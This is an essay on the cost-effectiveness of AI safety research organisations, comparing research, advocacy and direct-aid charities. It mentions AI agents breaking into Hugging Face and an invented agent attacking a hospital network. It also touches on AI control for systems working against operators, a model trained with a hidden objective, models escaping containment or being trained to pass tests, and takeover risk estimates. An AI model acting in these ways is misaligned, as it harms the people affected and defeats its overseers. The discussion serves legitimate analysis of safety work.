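# Do AI safety research organisations achieve more than papers? The criticism and how to evaluate their cost-effectiveness

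## What AI safety research organisations do, who pays for them, and what cost-effectiveness means

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their makers did not intend. Universities, AI companies and nonprofit research organisations funded by donations all do some of this work. The public mostly sees the nonprofits' publications. Many donors to these nonprofits worry most about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Critics argue that papers are not evidence of reduced risk, and that the money would do more good in direct-aid charities, which deliver goods or services such as malaria nets to people in need. Evaluating this criticism requires some knowledge of the organisations and their budgets, and a clear definition of what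 it means for one donated dollar to do more good than another.

### Kinds of organisation

Technical research organisations look for ways to make AI systems safer. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, works on "AI control", meaning ways to limit the damage an AI system can do even if it is working against its operators. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) says that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, helped Redwood get started and still funds it. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) puts the grant that Redwood runs on at $36 million.

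OpenAI's other investigator was METR, which mainly tests models. It gives AI agents tasks that take skilled people a known length of time and records which ones the agents complete, so that developers and governments have some warning of dangerous abilities.

Policy research organisations, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, study what rules governments and companies should adopt. Field-building organisations bring more people into AI safety through courses, fellowships and workshops. MATS, for instance, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers who supervise a first project. Advocacy groups press for particular laws. One of them, Public First Action, campaigns in the United States for safeguards on AI and has received $40 million this year from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

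These categories overlap. Redwood publishes research, but its work on the Hugging Face break-in was closer to an accident inquiry, and a donor who counted only its papers would miss that work.

### Who pays, and how much

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving (2026) says it also directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives totals for technical AI safety, security and field-building: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and, if the year goes as planned, over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures are commitments, which can cover several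 years of an organisation's budget.

The other funders are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. The *Bulletin* doubles that half-year rise to estimate about $354 million for the full year. This method is crude because it counts any unusually large spring grant twice. Small donors contribute very little of this money. In 2025, 2,171 people gave $1.5 million to a Longview fund that is open to anyone.

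The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. It expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million in its 2025 round but ended up recommending $34.33 million (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). A forum post, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), classified the 89 recipients based on their websites and put AI's share at 86%, or about $29.5 million. SFF again estimated $10 million to $20 million for the main track of its 2026 round. The Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund are smaller still. The Long-Term Future Fund makes modest grants, many of them to individual researchers. Manifund is a website where people post projects and donors either choose among them or let someone who knows the field allocate a budget for them.

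For 2025, Coefficient Giving, Longview and the AI share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund add up to roughly $440 million in funding. This total may count some money twice, and it leaves out smaller funders.

People cite much larger figures in political arguments. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who is hostile to the field, has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI and their donors. Fortune (2025) reported that she had counted more than $1 billion in funding by late 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her research to argue that public distrust of AI is manufactured. In her October 2026 map, the total is about $2.9 billion. That total combines grants already made, recommendations and projections of future giving, so it is a poor measure of what organisations have had to spend.

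Much larger sums may come from Anthropic's stock market listing. The company priced its initial public offering on 18 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The value of three sets of charitable promises depends on the share price, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) explains their terms. Anthropic has put shares equal to 5% of the company into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns and controls, a stake worth about $74 billion on 23 November. About half of its staff take part in a programme under which the company adds one or three shares for every share an employee pledges. TechCrunch estimated the staff pledges at about $23 billion and the company's match at $53 billion when the stock was at about $95. Within days it had closed at $87.64, which lowers both estimates by 8%. Anthropic's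 seven founders have also said that they will give away 80% of their holdings. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price. At the offering price a month later, the pledge was worth $112 billion. In its filing, Anthropic describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

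No one knows how much of this will reach AI safety organisations. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027. Shares that go into donor-advised funds, accounts from which the donor recommends grants, may stay there longer, because the law sets no annual minimum for paying them out. The founders have named no recipients. Many founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which causes do the most good per dollar. It favours AI safety, but also global health. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes how charities for the poor and for animals are seeking donations from the same people. Even so, if one per cent of the staff pledges and matching shares went to safety organisations, they would receive about $760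 million at TechCrunch's price, more than twice what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan concludes from this that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies will rise and fall with the value of those companies.

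### From a paper to a harm avoided

Evaluators distinguish between an organisation's outputs, outcomes and impact. An output is something the organisation produces, such as a paper, a dataset, a report or a trained person. An outcome is a change in what someone else does because of an output. Impact is the harm that change prevents.

In an invented example, a research organisation spends $1 million on a paper about a monitor, a second AI system that reads everything an AI agent does and halts the agent when it tries to break into other computers. The paper is the output. The outcome is that a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, builds the monitor into its products. Two years later, the monitor halts an agent that was about to shut down a hospital network. The impact is the survival of patients who would otherwise have died. The organisation can point to its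 paper on the day of publication, but it may never learn about the hospital, because a prevented disaster leaves few traces.

An organisation's theory of change is its stated chain of steps from its work to its impact. Here the chain holds only if engineers at the developer read the paper, the monitor works outside the laboratory, and the developer keeps it switched on when it slows the product down. Listing these conditions shows a donor where the plan could fail, but does not establish that they hold.

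Even if every link in the chain holds, the organisation deserves only part of the credit. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the organisation or without the donation, which are separate questions. Without the organisation, the developer's own staff might have invented the monitor six months later. Without the donation, another funder might have paid for the same paper, which is plausible when one foundation is committing $1 billion a year. The same problem arises with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges, in which the funder promises to add, say, one dollar for each dollar from outside donors, up to a limit. An outside donor who gives $1,000 moves $2,000 to the organisation, but adds $2,000 worth of good to the world only if the funder would otherwise have left its $1,000 unspent.

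Since nobody knows in advance whether a paper will matter, evaluators work with expected value: each possible result multiplied by its probability, then summed. Suppose the developer has a 20% chance of adopting the monitor, and a 50% chance that it would not have found an equivalent in time by itself. Suppose also that an attack which kills 1,000 people has a 10% chance of happening without the monitor and a 6% chance with it. The expected number of lives saved is then

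0.20 × 0.50 × (0.10 − 0.06) × 1,000 = 4,

and the cost is $250,000 per life. All these inputs are made up, and the result moves in proportion to each of them. If the attack would kill a million people instead of a thousand, the same paper saves 4,000 lives in expectation at $250 each, with no new evidence about the paper at all.

Cost-effectiveness is the good done per dollar, measured either on average across past spending or at the margin, for additional money. Suppose the organisation had already spent $9 million on earlier projects that save 90 lives in expectation, an average cost of $100,000 per life. The next million, which pays for the monitor, saves only four in expectation, so the marginal cost is $250,000 per life. A donor deciding today cares about the marginal figure, because a new donation won't change the earlier projects. Organisations tend to do their best projects first,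 which is one reason an organisation with a good record can have poor uses for new money. New money can also do more good per dollar than past spending, when an organisation has already trained its staff and lacks only the money to employ them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times, warns in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that purely marginal thinking rewards organisations for putting their best work at risk. If donors pay only for what would otherwise collapse, a charity that funds its core programme first and asks for help with the rest will look worse than one that does the reverse.

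### What a malaria-net charity pays to save a life

GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and recommends the most cost-effective, has produced the standard benchmark for direct aid. Its *Why is it so expensive to save lives?* (2021) works through the calculation for a $4,500 donation. The money buys and delivers about 1,000 insecticide-treated nets at about $4.50 each. People use 795 of them, which protect 1,431 people. In an ordinary year, about 12 of these people would die of any cause. The evidence on treated nets suggests that they reduce this number to 11.4, preventing 0.6 deaths a year. GiveWell's total of 1.3 lives saved implies that the nets protect people for a little over two years. GiveWell then deducts what other funders would have paid for anyway, leaving about one life saved.

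This calculation has the same parts as the invented monitor example: an output (nets delivered), an outcome (people sleeping under them), an impact (deaths averted) and a counterfactual. But researchers can check more of it. Surveyors can visit homes and count nets in use, and researchers can compare death rates in places with and without them. GiveWell has 15 people on malaria research alone, who together work more than 20,000 hours a year. Even so, how much to deduct for other funders remains a matter of judgement.

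Coefficient Giving (2026) announced the most recent large grant on 24 August 2026. It and GiveWell will pay the Against Malaria Foundation $276 million for about 90 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the campaigns to avert roughly 67,000 deaths, mostly among children under five. Simple division gives about $4,100 per death averted, though GiveWell's full model may adjust that figure. Without the grant, 10 of the country's 26 provinces would have had no funding for the 2027–2029 campaign, which is unusually concrete evidence about the counterfactual. Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, often use a round figure of $5,000 per life.

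Other programmes can be cheaper. GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023) includes a later estimate, from 2024, of about $3,000 per life saved by giving children in Nigeria preventive malaria medicine during the rainy season. A monthly course costs $1.37 and the average child receives 4.4 courses, which comes to about $6 per child. The estimate therefore implies about one life saved for every 500 children treated.

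Cost-effectiveness also varies within a single charity. In its 2023 model of the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveWell rated nets in Guinea at 17.3 times the value of giving the money directly to poor households, and nets in Chad at 4.8 times. An average across all the foundation's countries would therefore mislead a donor whose money was going to Chad.

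## What the critics say, and how defenders of research reply

Critics of AI safety research organisations make four claims that people often confuse. Some say the organisations' papers change nothing, and some say nobody measures whether they do. Others say the money should go instead to advocates who press governments for laws, or to direct-aid charities. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a donor could believe that safety papers have changed how companies build AI and still conclude that the next million dollars should pay for lobbyists.

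### Whether the papers change anything

Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, came away from a 2015 effective altruism conference worried that a movement with a record of helping the poor was drifting into speculation about a technology that did not exist. He takes this back in *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026). Chris Olah, whom he met there, more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it computes. Buck Shlegeris, who also attended, founded Redwood Research. Matthews discloses that he now works for Coefficient Giving, which funds Redwood.

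A commenter called Henry wrote under the post that being right about how important AI would become is different from having made it safer. He says he is ignorant of what the field does, but his counterfactual argument is serious. He thinks AI companies would have paid for interpretability research anyway, because customers do not want a product that nobody understands. Any firm trying to sell a reliable AI system also has reason to look for misbehaviour and build checks against it, which is how he understands Redwood's work. He could name no breakthrough from Redwood in five years, or from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 25. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had published doubts about the institute in 2012.

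To establish that "the papers change nothing", Henry would have to show that developers and governments would have taken the same precautions at about the same time without the research. One well-documented case of a company adopting a nonprofit's method would refute the claim, but it would not show whether the papers change enough to justify their cost.

Some of the replies missed this. One commenter cited an experiment in which teams of auditors tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, while a fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Henry objected that finding a planted fault is like killing cancer cells in a petri dish. Another commenter noticed that Henry had asked whether the safety movement made interpretability start earlier or grow faster, which a successful experiment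 doesn't answer.

One defender came closer by comparing companies. They counted citations to the past year's interpretability papers and found Anthropic and Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, with everyone else far behind. If customer demand alone drove this research, we would expect rival companies to do similar amounts. The defender called the search crude, and Anthropic's publishing habits distort the count. The comparison is also better evidence about the people who founded and staffed Anthropic than about papers from donor-funded nonprofits, so a donor to a nonprofit learns little from it.

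Another defender listed things the movement had helped to build, including better-staffed government AI safety institutes, outside evaluators such as METR, and training programmes such as MATS. A reader replied that these are intermediate steps in the theory of change, and that Henry doubts such steps lead to the final goal. The defender answered that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. That discussion began in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Evaluators can now examine a real failure by asking which published safeguards OpenAI had in place and whether others would have stopped the agents.

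The same defender argued that some of this work would have happened anyway, but that having it earlier is still better. The force of Henry's objection then depends on how much earlier the work happened. If a nonprofit's paper brings a safeguard forward by six months, the paper's value is the harm the safeguard prevents in those six months, which could be none or a great deal.

### Whether anyone measures the results

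Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, complain that cost-effectiveness calculations are rare for AI safety, although much of effective altruism's money now goes there. (The second author is Austin Chen of Manifund.) From its first day, by contrast, GiveWell let readers open its spreadsheets and change the assumptions. Abramovitch and Austin accept that AI safety funders may make similar calculations privately, but they object that outsiders cannot check them.

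They started with YouTube channels because view counts are public. Even so, within a day Michaël Trazzi, a creator they had rated, objected that they had understated the time people spent watching his short videos by a factor of ten. His own figures for viewing and costs raised his score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch welcomed corrections to the data but stood by his cost figure because it included Trazzi's unpaid weeks as well as the paid ones.

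Published evaluations are scarce partly because few people gain from writing them. A comment under *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* points out that the large funders can show their analyses to their own donors and will receive money whether or not they publish, while publishing exposes them to criticism. Few people are good at evaluation, and those who are would have to publicly criticise colleagues in a small field. In April 2026 Austin wrote under the same post that Manifund was not preparing any more evaluations.

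Publishing an estimate does not help much if nobody checks its inputs. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a 2026 calculation, misquoted the forecasting group Samotsvety as putting the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.75%. The group's actual figure, from 2022, was 25%, so any estimate proportional to that input would be wrong by a factor of 33. The author, who had used an AI model to find sources, later admitted the error and now endorses the piece only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

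The claim that "nobody measures" is therefore literally false. Critics could more defensibly say that funders rarely test their decisions against later results in public, though proving even this would require access to funders' private files. The lack of measurement also doesn't show that the research has no effect, since an unmeasured effect can be large. And without a measure of what research achieves, critics who want the money spent elsewhere can't show that advocacy or malaria nets achieve more.

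### Whether direct aid would save more lives

Henry also thought that the movement would have done more good if it had kept to malaria nets, better conditions for farmed hens, and high earners giving away their salaries. He suspected that it lost supporters as well as money because of AI safety. A comment under *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten) makes the case with numbers. The paper discussed there values a life at $10 million and concludes that removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. GiveWell's charities save a life for about $5,000, so the commenter calls them roughly 2,000 times cheaper.

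That comparison mixes two kinds of price, because the $10 million is the most a society should pay to save a life, according to the paper, while the $5,000 is what a charity does pay. A fair comparison would set the $5,000 against the actual cost of saving a life through AI safety research, which depends on how much another dollar lowers the risk. For a donor who counts only lives saved, direct aid is the better choice if $5,000 given to a research organisation saves less than one life in expectation. The commenter does not claim to have shown this, and adds that future generations and the difficulty of expanding proven health programmes both count in favour of AI safety.

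One reply to Henry was that nets look much worse if AI kills everyone within a few years. This is correct, because most of the people nets save are small children, and the usual estimates of benefit assume that they live full lives. But a 10% chance of extinction in the near future reduces the value of a net by only about a tenth, and a 50% chance only halves it. Henry also said that a threat's existence doesn't justify moving money towards it, or else the movement should have begun with nuclear weapons and asteroids. The case for research has to rest on how much research reduces the danger.

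A third commenter defended the turn to AI on financial grounds. Early interest in AI led some effective altruists to found or join Anthropic, and the fortunes they have pledged may one day pay for many bed nets. This could be a very large benefit, but it would come from owning shares in an AI company, so it does not help a donor judge the value of another research paper.

### The case for advocacy

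Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied the United States Congress for AI safety laws. Green-Lowe (2025), in the essay series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, argues that AI governance (work on the rules that governments and companies adopt) has too many people studying policy and too few promoting it. He has no complaint about technical research, because he expects companies to take up most good technical ideas by themselves.

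Green-Lowe thinks that the central problem in governance is incentives. A company that releases a dangerous model early keeps the profit, while the public bears most of the harm if something goes wrong. He thinks a law could change that and more knowledge won't, so he ranks work by its distance from the people who make and enforce laws. Lobbyists are one step away, people who draft bills are two, people who comment on others' proposals are three, and writers of general theory are at least four. He puts most governance research in the last two groups. One of his examples is a 73-page paper by RAND, an American think tank, on whether AI could cause human extinction. It mainly recommends more research, and he finds nothing in it that a particular official could act on.

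Indirect work can still be valuable if enough people use it. A full-time surveyor makes sense for a thousand builders but not for two. Green-Lowe argues by analogy that a few dozen advocates cannot use the ideas of several hundred researchers.

This argument depends on how much research improves each advocate's work, as a simple model shows. Suppose political progress equals *A* × *R*ᵃ, where *A* is the number of advocates, *R* is the number of researchers, and the exponent *a* measures the strength of that effect. If the total number of people is fixed, progress is greatest when there are *a* researchers for every advocate. With *a* = 0.5, doubling the researchers makes each advocate about 40% more effective, and the best mix is one researcher to two advocates. For 3.6 researchers per advocate to be the best mix, doubling the researchers would have to make each advocate 12 times as effective,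 which is hard to believe.

Green-Lowe's conclusion follows easily from the model, but the model assumes that research matters only when advocates use it, that every advocate helps, and that the hundredth advocate adds as much as the first. Defenders of research reject one or more of these assumptions.

### How Green-Lowe counted

The figure of 3.6 comes from Green-Lowe's tally of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in American AI governance. He went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn and sorted people by job title. He counted a "policy analyst" or "fellow" as a researcher, and a "communications director" or "government relations associate" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisation did. He says he made snap judgements about whether someone worked on AI governance at all. He didn't publish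 the list, partly because some organisations prefer not to advertise their concern with catastrophic risk, but he offered to show it to people with good reason to ask.

Including most of the people he left out would have strengthened his conclusion. He left out 22 staff at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and 64 researchers at three British organisations whose work is relevant to American policy. Adding all of them would raise the ratio to about 5.2. He also left out the ten people at his own organisation, which was about to close. If all ten had counted as advocates, the ratio would have fallen to 3.1.

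Counting people by job title is a weaker part of the argument, because researchers also brief officials. Green-Lowe tests this by assuming that every researcher spends a tenth of their time on advocacy and does it half as well as a professional. The ratio of research to advocacy is then still nearly three to one. The two would be equal only if researchers spent about 36% of their time on advocacy and did it as well as professionals. His conclusion that researchers outnumber advocates is therefore fairly safe for early 2025, at least among people who favour some regulation, since he left out those who oppose it.

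The figures for money are rougher. Dickens's *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap* reviewed 77 organisations and reported quick estimates that work on getting policies adopted receives less than a tenth as much money as research. Tristan Williams, a former employee of the Center for AI Policy, put lobbying's share of all AI safety money at about 2.5%, or $20 million a year, with a range of 1% to 15% because funders don't publish all their political grants. American tax law explains part of the gap, since gifts to groups that mainly lobby are not tax-deductible and many foundations cannot make them. The gap has probably narrowed since then. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action in 2026 is twice Williams's estimate of the whole field's annual lobbying money, although campaign groups of this kind mostly try to sway voters.

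### What the Center for AI Policy achieved

The Center for AI Policy started with money from private donors and a small funder, Lightspeed Grants. Its main proposal was a licensing system that would give the government emergency powers and require developers of the most powerful models to get independent audits. It also drafted more modest bills to protect whistleblowers and strengthen cybersecurity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported it more than once, but other large funders did not. In 2025 Green-Lowe announced that it would close within 30 days unless it found new donors. It later laid off most of its staff, keeping a small reserve to review federal bills.

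In two years the staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides and eight briefings that reached over 150 of them. In at least five meetings in December 2024, aides were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws do not cover AI developers. Besides these outputs, the organisation reported some outcomes. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills, one of which widened the powers of a safety office. Three offices quoted its endorsements in press releases. An edit reduces risk only if the bill passes and someone enforces it, and Williams admits that nobody really knows what impact the organisation had.

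The Center for AI Policy's exact annual budget is not public. Salaries make up most of the direct costs in its *Support CAIP's Advocacy Work in 2025*. After the layoffs, it said it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months to restart. Two years at that rate would cost $3.6 million, or almost $9,000 per meeting, though the staff also did other work and the organisation may have spent less in its early days.

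The closure is weak evidence that funders are biased against advocacy. Williams says the organisation hired too fast, put people in jobs that did not suit them, and lost two founding team members after disagreements about direction, mistakes that would have worried any donor. Coefficient Giving had meanwhile made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, according to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*. Williams still sees a bias because the major funders employ about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. Green-Lowe makes the same complaint and criticises funders for judging applications too informally.

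### Political will as the bottleneck

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay published in the summer of 2026, extends the case to Europe and the United Nations. Charbel, who wrote it, runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and he tells readers to discount his views accordingly. He argues that companies and governments already know of many useful precautions and do not take them. SaferAI, which rates how companies manage risk, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic, while a company that copied the best practice of every rival would score 59%. Shlegeris, who has spent years on technical research at Redwood, similarly says that about 40 known measures, none very hard, would probably remove much of the problem, but he has come to expect companies to adopt few of them.

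Charbel attributes the failure to ignorance. He estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. At least a third of those he has met in international forums did not know that serious people were worried. The essay also reports that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI contained the word "takeover", meaning AI systems seizing control from people. A reader who had an AI model read the submissions found that 108, or 7%, raised concerns about losing control of AI. Charbel replied that only about ten described a danger to humanity's existence. His original search had looked only for exact words, so it missed submissions that raised concerns in other terms.

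Charbel uses numbers from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood to show what political will could be worth. Greenblatt had put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on much as now, and at about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement that slows development. In a comment on the essay, Greenblatt said he now expected a smaller reduction, and Charbel changed the second figure to 19%. These guesses compare two possible worlds, so even if they are right, they do not give the value of a donation. On the revised numbers, a campaign that made the agreement one percentage point more likely would lower the risk by 0.26 percentage points, but someone would still have to estimate what the campaign costs and whether it can change the odds that much. The scenario behind the new figures requires the United States and China to reach an agreement by 2029.

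There is little evidence that advocacy changes minds. Charbel's best case is Canada, where a single employee of the campaign group ControlAI persuaded members of parliament from several parties to sign a statement on superintelligence, and parliamentary hearings followed. In the United States, about 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and the number has doubled roughly every five and a half months. Advocates may have caused some of that growth, but AI models also became far more capable in that time. Charbel concedes that Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, may have raised political awareness of cyber risk more than all campaign groups combined. He adds that the officials he met afterwards worried only about hacking.

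He would like at least one advocate, and perhaps three, for every researcher in American AI governance. The essay includes no calculation for either figure.

### Replies on behalf of research

Advocacy can do harm, while a failed research project mostly wastes effort. A clumsy campaign can tie AI safety to one political party or produce a bad law, which Congress rarely repeals. The usual example is President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked. One critic of Green-Lowe argued that the order turned Republicans against a cause on which they had been fairly neutral. Green-Lowe considers their opposition shallow and blames the decision to go around Congress. He advises advocates to back only bills with sponsors from both parties.

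Charbel replies that AI policy is already partisan. He also argues that if the chance of a takeover is close to 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than passing a flawed law. People who put the risk much lower, such as the policy writer Dean Ball, reach the opposite conclusion from the same reasoning. Research carries risks too. One of Henry's opponents mentioned reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Safety researchers helped to develop it, and it may have sped up AI progress.

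Advocates also need worked-out proposals to ask for. Richard Ngo, a writer on AI governance, argues that raising alarm without concrete proposals can push people towards harmful responses, such as founding another AI company to win the race. Green-Lowe's account of "orphaned" policies partly supports this. He lists good ideas that have no champion, and many of them also lack a draft that a legislator could introduce. He would assign 10% to 20% of the governance field to drafting and similar work. He and the defenders of research are closer on this point than his ratio suggests, since both want more research that produces usable text.

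Charbel's own practice is good evidence of research's value. In every presentation to policymakers he uses one paper on "agentic misalignment", which shows AI models behaving dangerously in tests, and he says it works much better than earlier demonstrations. Research on audiences can also keep advocates from spending years repeating the wrong message. A professional advocate commenting on the essay described a trial by Social Change Lab, with about 3,500 participants, that compared eleven harms from AI. People raised job losses most readily, but reading about them did little to make anyone act, and extinction resonated least.

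Adding advocates may also bring diminishing returns. Green-Lowe estimates that the average congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. Advocates say they increase this time by making the subject interesting, but that may be less true of the tenth visitor than of the first few. Persuasion is also slow. Charbel cites an experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the best methods known, moved attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that officials need to hear the message many times from different people, but the result also suggests that changing each mind will be expensive.

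Research often takes years to produce benefits. Green-Lowe agrees that the field was right to concentrate on research ten years ago but says it has now done enough. A commenter on Charbel's essay cited the economist Milton Friedman's idea that governments in a crisis adopt whatever plans are already available. Charbel answered that they adopt plans whose champions they already trust. Both may be right, and the Center for AI Policy itself worked mainly by preparing bills for a crisis. If dangerous AI is only three years away, a ten-year research programme will finish too late, but so will a campaign that needs decades to build support, as the environmental movement did.

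These arguments show that the number of people doing each kind of work can't settle where the next dollar should go, though they don't justify a policy paper that nobody in government reads. A skilled lobbyist with a drafted bill and contacts in both parties may well be worth more than another theorist, but an inexperienced lobbyist without a bill or contacts may do harm.

### The charge of too much influence

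Another group of critics thinks AI safety organisations have far too much power. Weiss-Blatt's maps of donors and recipients are part of this argument, as is Sacks's claim that public distrust of AI is manufactured. The most persuasive version is that a handful of donors pay for the institutes, the training programmes and the campaigns, so officials who hear the same warning from six groups may mistake it for six independent opinions.

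Some advocates supply evidence for this themselves. Green-Lowe says certain organisations concerned with catastrophic risk present themselves as ordinary think tanks with broad interests. He believes officials see through this and trust them less. Charbel describes a joint document that about ten groups submitted to an international consultation. It named no specific risk, although most of the groups had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI. Charbel refused to sign the document. The groups left the risks out because they feared officials would stop reading, but an official who later learned what they believed could reasonably feel misled.

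A critic who alleges excessive influence would have to show that laws or public opinion would be different without this money, and adding up grants does not show that. In Brussels, at least, industry has much better access than civil society. Of the 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with companies and trade groups and 12 with civil society, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying. Advocates have had more success elsewhere. The Secure AI Project, a small advocacy group, worked closely with the legislators behind New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of the most powerful models. About 150 of the 400 people trained by ML4Good, a programme that Charbel founded, now work at places such as the EU's AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute and MATS.

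The movement may have had its largest influence on AI companies. A commenter under Matthews's post suggested that early safety advocates helped start the race they feared by introducing DeepMind's founders to one another and encouraging the creation of OpenAI, though the commenter had not looked into the history closely enough to judge. The title of henryaj's reply to Matthews, *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, points to the same worry. If the story is true, the movement had a large effect, but it made the world more dangerous.

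The charges of too little and too much influence can both be true if they concern different activities. Most policy papers could go unread while a few well-placed people, trained or funded by the same donors, shape a law or found a company. Organisations can also have influence without reducing risk, for example when a government adopts a rule that companies easily satisfy. The charges conflict when they concern the same work. A paper that no official has read cannot have created public distrust, and a critic who believes that research institutes wrote the rules on AI cannot also dismiss their work as papers with no effect.

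## Stating in advance how the work should reduce risk, and how funders decide now

Arguments about a research organisation's influence often go unresolved because nobody agreed beforehand what would count as influence. Afterwards, an organisation can nearly always point to something, such as a citation, a friendly meeting or a former employee who now works for a regulator. A donor can avoid this problem by asking for the theory of change before funding the work, and by insisting on predictions that could prove wrong.

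### A theory of change that can fail

A useful theory of change specifies who must use the research, what they must do differently, and by when. It also describes what a donor would see if that didn't happen. A claim like "Our research will inform decision-makers and make advanced AI safer" could never be shown to have failed, because almost anyone counts as a decision-maker and there is no deadline.

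For a technical method such as the hypothetical monitor for AI agents discussed earlier, the engineers who run a frontier developer's agents must switch it on for real customers. A donor might allow 18 months for this, since later agents may be able to fool the monitor. The plan has failed if, by then, the developer's safety documents mention no such monitor and its engineers can't remember trying one. Another team could also repeat the experiment on a newer model within six months. If the monitor misses most attacks in that test, the donor doesn't need to wait to see whether the developer adopts it.

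For a test of dangerous capabilities, the user is whoever decides when to release a model. The testers need access several weeks before the release date, and they need to agree with the developer on a score that would trigger a delay or extra safeguards. The theory fails if the testers never get access, or if a model reaches that score and the company releases it unchanged. A donor learns little from a low score, because the company would have released the model anyway. The test must also measure something real. *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* warns that a laboratory test is a poor guide to effects such as a model's economic impact, which depends heavily on the society around it.

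For a policy paper, the user might be the staff of a legislative committee drafting an AI bill. They would need to add the paper's proposed clause to the bill before the committee votes, and anyone could check the published text to see whether they did. According to Green-Lowe, few governance papers have such a specific user. A more theoretical paper can still meet the standard if its authors name another organisation that has agreed to turn the idea into a draft law.

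Organisations should also give a probability for each step, because a plan with many steps is less likely to succeed than it sounds. If a plan has four steps and each has a 60% chance of success once the previous ones have worked, the whole plan has a 13% chance.

### The dispute over model testing

In 2023, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and deception, published an unusually complete theory of change. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* describes several ways tests could reduce risk. A developer might learn that a model is dangerous before releasing it. Researchers could find out whether a safety technique works, and try again if it doesn't, instead of learning from an accident. Alarming results might also persuade governments to regulate.

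Apollo then lists eight assumptions and says that if they are wrong, auditing may be a poor use of people and time. The first two are that regulations require independent audits and require action after a worrying result. Others are that developers can stop a model from escaping during training, that only a few organisations can build the most powerful models, and that nobody trains models to pass the tests.

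*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* (2026) criticises these assumptions, though its author thanks Apollo for writing its plan down, since few organisations do. He writes of the first two assumptions, "There is no such regulation," and knows of no outside test that led anyone to block, delay or restrict a model. He concludes that testing is worth little until governments ban dangerous capabilities, and that it draws money and effort away from campaigning for a ban. He has an interest in this conclusion, since he advises ControlAI, a campaign group he suggests funding instead.

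Commenters replied that regulations do exist, including the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. One said that testers had helped get such laws passed. Another pointed out that the code of practice under the European act calls for outside evaluation of the most serious risks. This refutes the essay's flat statement, but only the first of Apollo's assumptions is about whether audits happen. A law can require a company to submit to a test without specifying what the company must do if the result is bad, and the commenters quoted no provision that specifies this.

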